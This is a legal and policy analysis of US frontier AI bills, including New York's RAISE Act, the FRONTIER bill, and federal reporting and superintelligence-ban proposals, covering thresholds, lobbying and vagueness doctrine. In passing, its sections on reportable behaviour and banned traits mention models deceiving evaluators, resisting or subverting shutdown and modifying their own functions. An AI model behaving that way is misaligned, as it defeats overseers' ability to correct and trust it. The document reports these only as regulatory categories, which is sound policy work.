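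The clause applied when a model "attained" a threshold, so it would have missed some important cases. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI activated stronger safeguards only as a precaution, and neither would clearly have had to report. A better version would also have covered a developer that could no longer rule the capability out. OpenAI had concluded by September 2026 that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which the clause would easily have covered. OpenAI made that conclusion public anyway, but the clause would have mattered most for a company that preferred not to disclose one.

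A reporting duty might also encourage companies to set their thresholds higher or to delay concluding that a model has crossed one. That incentive would be strong if crossing a threshold meant halting development. It seems fairly weak for a confidential notice that takes perhaps a few hours of staff time, particularly since companies already have to assess their models. California gave up a useful warning for little apparent gain in flexibility, though the warning would have been more useful if the state had been able to act on it.

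### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model after finding that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The finding would be a judgment about risk and would not require a test score. If the Secretary had published methods for assessing such risks, a technical assessment would have to apply them before the finding, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any.

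The process has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the company a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent for that, the order could come first. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order could last no more than 45 days. If the company waited until day 10 to request a hearing, the decision could come as late as day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

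A final order would need a written finding with the facts and reasons, and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The company could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn it as arbitrary or unlawful. Courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional claims. Violations could carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to ten years in prison. Orders would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs.

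The main uncertainty is what "imminent" would mean. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, the risk has to exist now but the disaster does not have to be close, so the Secretary could suspend a model because terrorists might use it several years later. A company would reply that "imminent" ordinarily means the danger is immediate. The difference matters because a model with a newly discovered ability to help make weapons would meet the broad reading much sooner than the narrow one.

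No federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this power, unless another law expressly allowed it. Companies would face a stronger power than any in SB 53, but they would know which official could use it and how to appeal.

### Replacing state law

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while the country had no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The FRONTIER bill would create a federal framework and stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

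It is unclear what "new" means here. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they took effect in January 2026. A developer could answer that the FRONTIER bill stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and that a ban on enforcement would make little sense if every existing law survived. The developer's reading seems closer to the purpose of a single national standard, but a court would have to decide.

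The ban on state rules also protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers above the compute threshold. If a company trained a highly capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a thief stole the weights, the federal law would not require the company to report the theft, and a state could not pass a new law requiring it to. The Under Secretary could not close the gap by lowering the threshold, because the bill allows only increases. Limiting the ban to developers with federal duties would let states close the gap without making any frontier developer follow two sets of rules.

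The FRONTIER bill has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. SB 53 remains in force, so a frontier developer still has no duty under California law to report the theft of its model weights if no one is hurt.

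## New York's RAISE Act: the text before and after industry lobbying

Both houses of the New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after six months of lobbying, but only once legislators had agreed to replace most of the text. Comparing the two versions provides a fairly direct test of how much lobbying matters.

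The June bill had no capability threshold for lobbyists to oppose. Its strictest clause depended on a judgment of risk, barring a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The rewrite dropped that ban. It also introduced capability thresholds to New York law, because Hochul based the new text on California's SB 53, which requires large developers to describe their own thresholds.

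### What the sponsors gave up before the vote

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Bores gave the leading AI companies an early draft in 2024 and a second that December, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He recalls that some groups responded in detail, but that Californian venture capital groups declined to suggest changes and later paid for a campaign against the bill.

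An earlier print of the bill on the New York State Senate website was considerably stricter than the one that passed. It required annual independent audits, protected employees who reported dangers, and voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. It also required each developer's safety protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to check easily whether the developer had followed it. Legislators removed all four provisions before the vote.

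Industry groups had asked legislators to remove the audits. R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a May 12 letter to legislative leaders with nine signatories, including the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, argued that audits and other checks before release would slow innovation and hurt small firms most. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), dated June 9, objected that there were still too few auditors and no agreement on the standards they should apply.

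In TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, Bores says the audits were dropped from the bill because the industry refused to accept them. He was campaigning against the same industry at the time, but the letters support his account. This is the most direct evidence in New York that companies' opposition led to the removal of a particular clause.

Despite the concessions, the trade association CCIA (2025) urged Hochul on June 17 to veto the bill, arguing in part that it would eliminate legal protections that developers use to manage the risk of misuse by others. That complaint fits the clause on contract terms, which was no longer in the passed bill. CCIA also said that developers would be liable for whatever third parties did with their models, but the passed bill gave victims no new right to sue. It counted harm by another person as the developer's only if the developer's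 activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable result, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm.

### The June bill and the law that replaced it

A New York governor can send legislators proposed edits, known as a redline, and sign a bill on condition that they pass the agreed changes in the next session. Hochul sent her redline on December 9, 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that it replaced the original bill with text almost identical to SB 53. After negotiations, legislators introduced the agreed amendments in January. Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

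The June column below is based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the last column is based on the amending bill the Senate published.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's redline, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Theft of model weights is an incident | If it is demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Only after harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
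| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same as in the redline |

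Suppose a company's tests show that a new model gives novices serious help with a pathogen and that its safeguards are easy to break. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have argued that the risk was unreasonable, sought a penalty of up to $10 million and asked a court to stop the release. The company could not have avoided the ban by keeping the model for its own staff, because the bill defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

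Under the amended law, the company has to publish a summary of its risk assessment and follow its own safety framework. The law therefore prohibits the release only if that framework does, in which case going ahead could cost the company $1 million.

The June bill also required developers to keep records of their tests for as long as a model was deployed and for five years afterwards, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. These records would have helped an investigator check a company's claim that a model lacked some dangerous ability. The amended law requires summaries of assessments and results, but does not require enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

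### A shorter deadline for fewer incidents

The definition of an incident changed more than the deadline did. The June bill listed four kinds of event besides critical harm itself: a model acting on its own without a user's request; the theft, escape or malicious use of model weights; a critical failure of controls; and unauthorised use. Each of these four counted as an incident only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

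Under this definition, whether a theft was reportable depended partly on the model's abilities. The theft of a model that had performed well on tests of weapons knowledge would itself have been evidence of increased risk, unlike the theft of one that could only write advertising copy. The amended law instead repeats California's definition, so a theft is not reportable until someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

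City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the return of the 72-hour deadline as a significant reversal. The deadline improves on California's 15 days, but the period starts only once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. As in California, that may be months after a model is stolen.

Gluck (2026) writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York still requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, but the amending bill does not contain that phrase. The closest remaining wording applies only to models that deceive their developers.

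### Companies with powerful models and little revenue

Both versions use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but they define large developers differently. The June bill counted a company as a large developer if it had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amended law's main duties apply only to companies that earn over $500 million a year. Transformer gives Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, as an example of a developer those duties don't yet cover, because observers think it is training large models without any revenue.

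The revenue test may also leave out Chinese developers, which generally earn less. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, Lapowsky's sources complained that the redline dropped a clause on distilled models intended to cover DeepSeek. Spending on training is a better criterion than revenue for a law about dangerous models, because earning revenue doesn't make a model more dangerous.

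Some of the changes made the law stricter. The June bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and no longer limits frontier models to those that cost over $100 million to train. It requires regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, although the penalties apply only to large developers. Large developers must also register, disclose their main owners and pay for the office that supervises them.

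The new office belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules under the Act. In California, officials can only recommend that the legislature update the main definitions. The department might write rules that demand clearer capability thresholds from developers. If it tried to set the thresholds itself, developers would surely reply that the Act requires them to describe how they define thresholds and leaves the choice to them.

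### Who spent money, and on what

State disclosure records give the firmest figures for lobbying. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in New York in 2025. One contract covered online petitions and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". The group also spent over $100,000 on online advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google advertisements about RAISE cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times.

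Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta focused their lobbying spending on bills like RAISE. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that a group of technology companies and universities ran an advertising campaign that reached more than two million people.

The best-known campaign, run by the super PAC Leading the Future, targeted Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Fortune (2025), it hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had spent $10 million against Katie Porter's bid for the US Senate in California.

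Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that an affiliate called Think Big spent $118,350 opposing Bores in December 2025. Its first advertisement, which attacked him for writing the RAISE Act, appeared the week Hochul sent her redline. Bores's primary was still many months away, so Lapowsky suggests the group may also have wanted to influence the governor. One person who had seen the redline said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her."

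That is only an anonymous person's guess. A single week of advertising probably did not produce the redline, although the super PAC's leaders had openly promised to defeat Bores, and Hochul faced re-election in 2026. The campaign continued after she signed the Act. Three entries from the second half of March 2026 in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on federal filings, show that Think Big spent about $420,000 more against Bores. By then the group could no longer stop the RAISE Act, but it could still try to keep Bores out of Congress and warn other legislators.

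Hochul raised money from both sides. David Dayen of *The American Prospect* reports that the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, and Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had recently held fundraisers for her. Bores also held one that raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had "no impact on government decisions".

San Francisco Public Press writes that Leading the Future itself donated to Hochul. The article also attributes the campaign to "champion responsible AI" to the super PAC, but state records connect it to the American Innovators Network. The publication may have confused the two groups, so its claim about the donation needs better evidence.

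The bill's supporters had less money but plenty of public backing. Transformer says they included labour groups, start-ups, investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers favoured the bill. On December 12 a group of parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed, in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025). Some of them had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Their main concern was children's safety, which the bill's clauses on weapons and autonomous crime hardly addressed.

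### What industry pressure can explain

The redline removed key provisions that the technology industry had opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). The May letter had objected to any system of checks before deployment. Hedger's *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025), written for NetChoice, had attacked the phrase "unreasonable risk". In October, CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) had listed the larger penalties and the shorter deadline among its concerns. The redline contained none of these provisions.

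But lobbyists did not get everything they wanted, and some changes went further than they had asked. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, but the redline did not reflect those preferences. Legislators then won back the 72-hour deadline and a higher penalty for repeated violations.

The industry's mixed reactions to the signing suggest that it did not simply dictate the law. Tech:NYC (2025) called alignment with California a positive step. American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* thanked Hochul for her amendments but complained of a patchwork of state laws. In January, CCIA (2026) asked the legislature for further improvements.

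### What matching California can explain

New York's wish to match California is the explanation best supported by the documents, because most of the new text comes from California's SB 53. It also accounts for changes that lobbyists had no reason to seek. For example, New York's law now requires quarterly summaries of internal risks, which Californian trade associations had opposed. Hochul's staff seem to have copied SB 53 as a whole, including the parts that companies disliked.

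There was a sensible case for copying SB 53, since developers could write one framework for both states and critics would find it harder to call state laws a patchwork. President Trump was promising an executive order against state AI laws that week, and some people had already proposed SB 53 as a national standard. But Lapowsky points out that large developers already had to follow SB 53, so a copy would add little except a second attorney general who could enforce it.

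Matching California is hard to distinguish from giving in to the industry, because the industry wanted New York to match California. Dayen notes that a Tech:NYC representative had told *The New York Times* this. California's legislators had also narrowed SB 53 in response to companies' objections, so New York adopted the results of that lobbying when it adopted the bill's text.

In the final negotiation, Hochul accepted differences from California on the deadline, the penalties, the register of owners and the powers of the new office, but not the ban on deployment or a coverage test based on computing costs. If she had wanted only uniformity, any of these differences would have been a problem. This suggests that she, or the companies she was listening to, objected to the ban itself, though the sponsors may also have bargained harder for other things.

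### What drafting problems can explain

Hochul's stated objection was to the bill's drafting. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), she wrote that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She said the changes would include AI frameworks with standardised criteria.

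The complaint had some merit, because the June bill did not define "unreasonable risk". Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what the term meant, and CCIA pointed out that the bill gave no criteria for an appropriate safeguard. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read "reasonable", but called this an issue common to many laws.

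The ban had a more specific flaw: it applied if deployment "would create" an unreasonable risk, and did not mention what the developer knew or how carefully it had tested the model. Under a literal reading, a company could run every sensible test, miss a dangerous ability and still break the law. This was a good reason to rewrite the ban, but legislators did not need to delete it. They could have used one sentence to require reasonable care to avoid the risk, or protected developers that had followed an approved testing procedure.

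The definition of a safety incident also needed work. An AI agent that books a hotel when its user asked only for a flight is arguably acting other than at the user's request. The requirement for evidence of increased risk would have excluded nearly all such cases, but the Consumer Technology Association fairly complained that the definition was ambiguous. A clearer list of incidents could still have included theft, even when no one had been injured.

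Drafting problems don't explain the smaller penalties or the new coverage test. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, though both amounts are equally specific. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is a drop from 2% of revenue to 0.2%. A coverage test based on revenue might be easier for an outsider to check than one based on computing costs, which developers estimate from market prices, but Hochul's memorandum doesn't make that argument in the passages that Berman and Oberfield quote.

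The new text is not much more specific either, relying on phrases such as "foreseeable and material risk" and "materially increased catastrophic risk". Gluck observes that neither New York's law nor California's requires any particular test. Developers must describe their thresholds "in detail", a phrase the sponsors won in the negotiations, but a company can set a threshold very high and still describe it in detail.

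Lobbying is therefore the best explanation for the loss of the audits, and matching California explains most of the new wording. The ban was probably lost because it was badly drafted, it had no counterpart in California, and the industry disliked it. Hochul might have asked for changes to the ban even without the lobbying, but the record contains no sign that she proposed a clearer one, as someone concerned only about the drafting might have done.

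### Audits in Illinois and a bill that Anthropic drafted

Illinois's SB 315 (2026) added the independent audits that legislators in California and New York had dropped, and AI companies were among its backers. Their support weakens the claim that industry opposition makes audits impossible to pass, and it shows that the industry does not always lobby as a single group. The trade associations that fought audits in New York represent hundreds of firms, most of which will never train a frontier model. A leading developer that already pays for outside reviews may gain from a law that requires its rivals to do the same.

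Compliance audits also raise fewer difficulties than a capability threshold, because auditors do not have to decide how much help with a weapon is too much. Legislators can address the objection that there were too few auditors in 2025 by delaying the start of the audit requirement.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. This power is similar to the emergency power in the FRONTIER bill. Anthropic had publicly recommended that June that the government be able to block risky models, but the draft would limit this power to cases that officials could rarely prove in advance.

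Suppose tests showed that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Under a capability threshold, the test result could be enough to stop the release. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would also have to show that a disaster was imminent, which might require evidence that someone was about to misuse the model. If the developer put the model online for anyone to download, that evidence could come too late.

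A narrow power would prevent officials from punishing a company for its politics or favouring a competitor, and a court could overturn an order that rested on a vague fear. Those are good reasons to require evidence, a hearing and a quick appeal, but not to require that the danger be imminent. Even without that requirement, a court could review whether a model had a specified ability and whether its safeguards were adequate.

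The draft would cover many more developers because it sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, which Anthropic recommends and David Sacks opposes. But it would give the government little power to stop the most dangerous models. Anthropic has promised to revise it.

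## Two federal bills that name capabilities, and the demand for legal certainty

Unlike Anthropic's draft, two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 attach legal consequences directly to what a model can do. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June. It would require developers to report certain capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit systems with certain capabilities and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Neither bill has become law.

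Both bills rely on vague words such as "materially" and "greatly". How serious this defect is depends on what a company loses by misinterpreting them, and courts take much the same view.

### Why people must be able to know the law in advance

American courts strike down laws that are too vague to follow. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality" or face fines or prison. Workers doing the same job earned different amounts, and it was unclear how far a locality extended. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Court gave two main reasons for rejecting vague laws. People deserve a fair chance to find out what the law forbids, and a vague law leaves police, judges and juries to decide case by case what it means.

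Courts tolerate less vagueness in a law when the penalty is criminal. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a village rule that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, explaining that civil laws can be vaguer than criminal ones because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. It said business regulations can also be vaguer because companies can study them in advance and ask officials what they mean. Large AI developers have the resources to do both.

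*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is especially relevant to clauses about dangerous abilities. A federal law lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court struck down that clause because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was. It did not object in general to laws under which courts decide whether someone's actual conduct created a substantial risk. By analogy, a clause about what a particular model did in a test is safer from a vagueness challenge than one about what such a model might cause.

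EU law applies a broader principle of legal certainty to taxes and charges as well as crimes. In *Gondrand Frères* (1981), a customs case, the EU's Court of Justice held that rules imposing charges must be clear and precise enough for people to know exactly what they owe. But the principle does not require a number. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping groups objected to a directive that required governments to penalise pollution caused by "serious negligence". The Court accepted the phrase because national legal systems already used the concept.

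European judges also expect professionals to take legal advice. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a supermarket manager who had sold products reserved for pharmacists, partly because he could have consulted a lawyer about the risk. A regulator could make the same argument against an AI company, but the company's lawyer would have no earlier cases showing how much help with a virus counts as "material".

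### What can make up for a vague word

One remedy is scienter, the guilty state of mind that a prosecutor must prove. *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) arose after a truck carrying a flammable chemical exploded in the Holland Tunnel. Federal rules required drivers with such loads to avoid tunnels "so far as practicable". The Supreme Court let the prosecution proceed because the government would have to prove that the company knew of a safer practicable route or had wilfully neglected to look for one. It added that anyone who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct takes the risk of crossing the line.

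That reasoning could easily apply to a company building the most advanced AI it can. But a scienter requirement helps most when a defendant was unsure of the facts. A developer may know exactly how much its model speeds up AI research and still not know whether a jury would decide that the model "greatly" accelerates it.

A safe harbour protects anyone who follows a specified procedure, however a court interprets the law's vague wording. Under American children's privacy rules, for example, a website complies if it follows industry guidelines approved by the Federal Trade Commission. An AI law could protect developers whose models scored below a set mark on named tests. Someone would still have to choose the tests, but a bad choice would do less harm than in a strict threshold, because a developer whose model scored too high could argue its case under the general wording.

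Agencies can also publish guidance, which does not bind the courts but may give a defence to a company that relied on it. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company charged with polluting a river could try to show that an agency's regulations had misled it.

An advance ruling gives one company an answer about its own case. Exporters can ask the Commerce Department to classify a product before they ship it. A company can ask the Justice Department whether a planned deal would break the law against bribing foreign officials, and the department must reply within 30 days of receiving complete information. A favourable reply creates a presumption that the deal is legal. AI developers could use a similar procedure for a finished model, but not before training, because officials would have no model to examine.

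### A duty to report what a model can do

LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor of the reporting bill, H.R. 9477, which was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on June 25. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft dated June 23, lists seven kinds of "reportable activity", and three of them are model capabilities, even though the bill's title mentions only incidents.

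A developer would have to report capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate" cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure. It would also have to report capabilities that could do the same for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons by helping people who would otherwise lack the ability. Both requirements apply only where the scale, speed or sophistication "could pose serious risks" to national security or public safety. The remaining clause covers evidence that a model can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research.

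The duty can begin before anyone has misused the model, as under the clause on crossed thresholds that California legislators deleted from SB 53. But Moran's bill itself describes the abilities, so a company could not delay a report by setting its own threshold high.

The word "could" here may mean that the model has the ability, whether or not anyone uses it, or only that the model might have it. Under the second reading, a developer that cannot rule out the ability would have to report. That reading would cover the precautionary decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2025. The first reading seems more natural, since the bill refers to "capabilities" and not to suspected capabilities.

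Whether a model "materially" helps an attacker depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's biological threshold compares models with the tools available in 2021, but the bill sets no baseline date. If the comparison includes every other model on the market, each developer could argue that its own model adds little. If it does not, almost any good programming model "could materially accelerate" an attacker's work. The requirement of serious risk narrows the clause, but it also depends on what "could" happen.

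The clause on AI research applies when a model has shown the ability "when unprompted", but models usually do research because an employee asked them to. Read literally, the clause would exclude most of the AI research that companies now give to models. The drafters may have meant that testers should not have coached the model towards the result. Commerce could adopt that reading in guidance, but it could not remove "unprompted" from the statute.

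The reporting deadline fits an incident better than a capability. A developer would have seven days from when it knows, or reasonably believes, that reportable activity "has occurred". A theft occurs on a particular day, but an ability may emerge over several months of training and testing. For an ability, the seven days would most sensibly run from the result that convinced the developer the model had it.

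### Tests and confidential reports

The bill also covers behaviour, such as deceiving evaluators or resisting shutdown. It excludes behaviour that appears only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate similar conduct in deployment. The last condition is hard to apply because developers often don't know whether an odd test result predicts anything about ordinary use. But without the exclusion, a company that tested its models harshly would have to file many more reports than one that hardly tested them.

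This exclusion does not apply to the clauses on cyberattacks, weapons and AI research. That makes sense, because developers hope to discover such abilities through testing before anyone misuses them.

A report could not serve as evidence against the developer in any civil, criminal or administrative case, except to enforce the reporting duty. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring other enforcement actions, and public records laws would not apply to it. Officials could still act on a report to prevent or respond to a danger, and the developer would remain liable if someone proved the same facts from independent evidence.

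These protections give companies much less reason to read the clauses narrowly, but the limits of the protections are unclear. If a report showed that a model could guide a novice through making a virus, and another law let officials suspend the model, a suspension would both regulate the developer and prevent a danger, and the exception for preventing danger probably permits it. It is less clear whether Commerce could use the reports to revise its own thresholds, although they would be some of the best evidence available.

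Commerce could impose a civil penalty of up to $2 million for each day a violation continues, after offering the developer a hearing. It would have to consider any good-faith effort to comply. The bill creates no criminal offence.

### A ban on superintelligence and its precursors

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3 and, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), introduced it on September 23. The definition of superintelligence narrowed between those dates. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published with the announcement, covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also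 cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Dropping "match" raises the threshold, since a model might equal people at most tasks well before it surpasses them. A court would still need to know which people to compare the model with, because a model could beat the average adult at most written tasks and still fall short of the best specialist in each field.

The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Reason describes two, on AI research and hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three: helping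 to design weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* listed on September 3 among the abilities the bill would ban.

The two bills overlap considerably in the abilities they name:

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
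|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | "Could materially enable or accelerate" attacks that could pose serious risks | Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers |
| Weapons | Uplift to people who would otherwise lack the ability | Capacity to "uplift" weapon design |
| AI research | "Materially accelerate or automate" it, "when unprompted" | "Automate or greatly accelerate" it |
| Deception | Behaviour suggesting an attempt to deceive operators or evaluators | Capacity to deceive humans |
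| Consequence | Report within seven days | No development, possession, funding or deployment |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | 20 years in prison |

The prison terms would apply "in some cases", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The sponsors' summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

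Alongside the ban, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Stan reports that the sponsors define advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Even the most ambitious capability bill in Congress therefore uses an operation count for the part companies would have to obey from the first day.

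### Whether the ban would cover models already in use

Reason argues that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Its best evidence is that the sponsors, when they introduced the bill, said current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are both traits listed in the bill.

A press release is weak evidence of what a statute covers, and the claim about AI research is open to dispute. "Automate" might mean performing the whole process without people, which would exclude a model that only writes code for human researchers. For "greatly accelerate", Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. By that estimate, AI's contribution alone added more than 50% to the earlier pace. Reason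 concedes that it is debatable whether this counts as "greatly".

The traits concerning hacking and deception are harder to explain away. Fairly weak models can mislead people, for instance by bluffing in a game. A court might require something more serious, because American judges normally read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. But a company could hardly rely on that when its employees might face prison.

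"Could lead to" is the vaguest phrase in the bill. If it covers traits beyond the six on the list, greater skill at mathematics might qualify, because it helps researchers build better AI. A jury would then have to imagine a chain of future developments and judge where it might end, which is much the same problem as in *Johnson*. If the phrase covers only those six traits, the bill is much clearer, though still very broad.

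Reason also criticises criminal liability for recklessness, which generally requires that a person consciously ignored a substantial risk. This requirement would protect a developer surprised by its model's abilities, at least until it learned of them and kept the model. It would give little protection to a company training a successor to a model that already had a listed trait. The sponsors compare the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but someone building a nuclear weapon knows what the finished device will do.

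The sponsors' public statements offer a partial answer. According to Roll Call, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people cannot control it or turn it off. In Sanders and Casar's summary, the new department would also supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could repair a model instead of destroying it.

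These statements describe a narrower law than the one Reason quotes. The precursor clause would cover a model that could hack into computers but reliably obeyed its operators, while a ban on uncontrollable AI would not. If the sponsors want to give companies time to remove an ability, the bill should explicitly allow them to possess the model during that time. The quoted clauses suggest that Reason is right about some current models, but its headline makes the problem sound more accidental than it is, since the sponsors did intend to stop companies from developing more advanced versions of these systems.

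According to Cappelletti, several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports creating an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be needed, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Reason points out that the September bill mentions the term only once, without defining it. A shorter bill would still need a definition, and Anthropic has found its own threshold for automated AI research hard to put into words.

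### One model under both bills

OpenAI's Astra is a good test case because the company has published its own conclusions about the model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra did. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released Astra on September 3, the day Sanders announced the ban.

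Suppose Moran's bill had been in force and Commerce had already designated Astra as a covered model. Astra's cyber abilities would plainly have been reportable. If the seven days began on September 1, the report would have been due on September 8, five days after the release. If "could" includes abilities that a developer cannot rule out, they would have begun by August 7 at the latest, and the report would have been due on August 14, almost three weeks before the release. (Commerce could demand a faster report if the model presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.)

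OpenAI might be less sure about biology, where it has treated other models as High without definitive evidence. But it would probably report an ability even if its lawyers saw only a 20% chance that a court would consider it reportable. An unnecessary report would take some staff time, while a report ten days late could cost up to $20 million.

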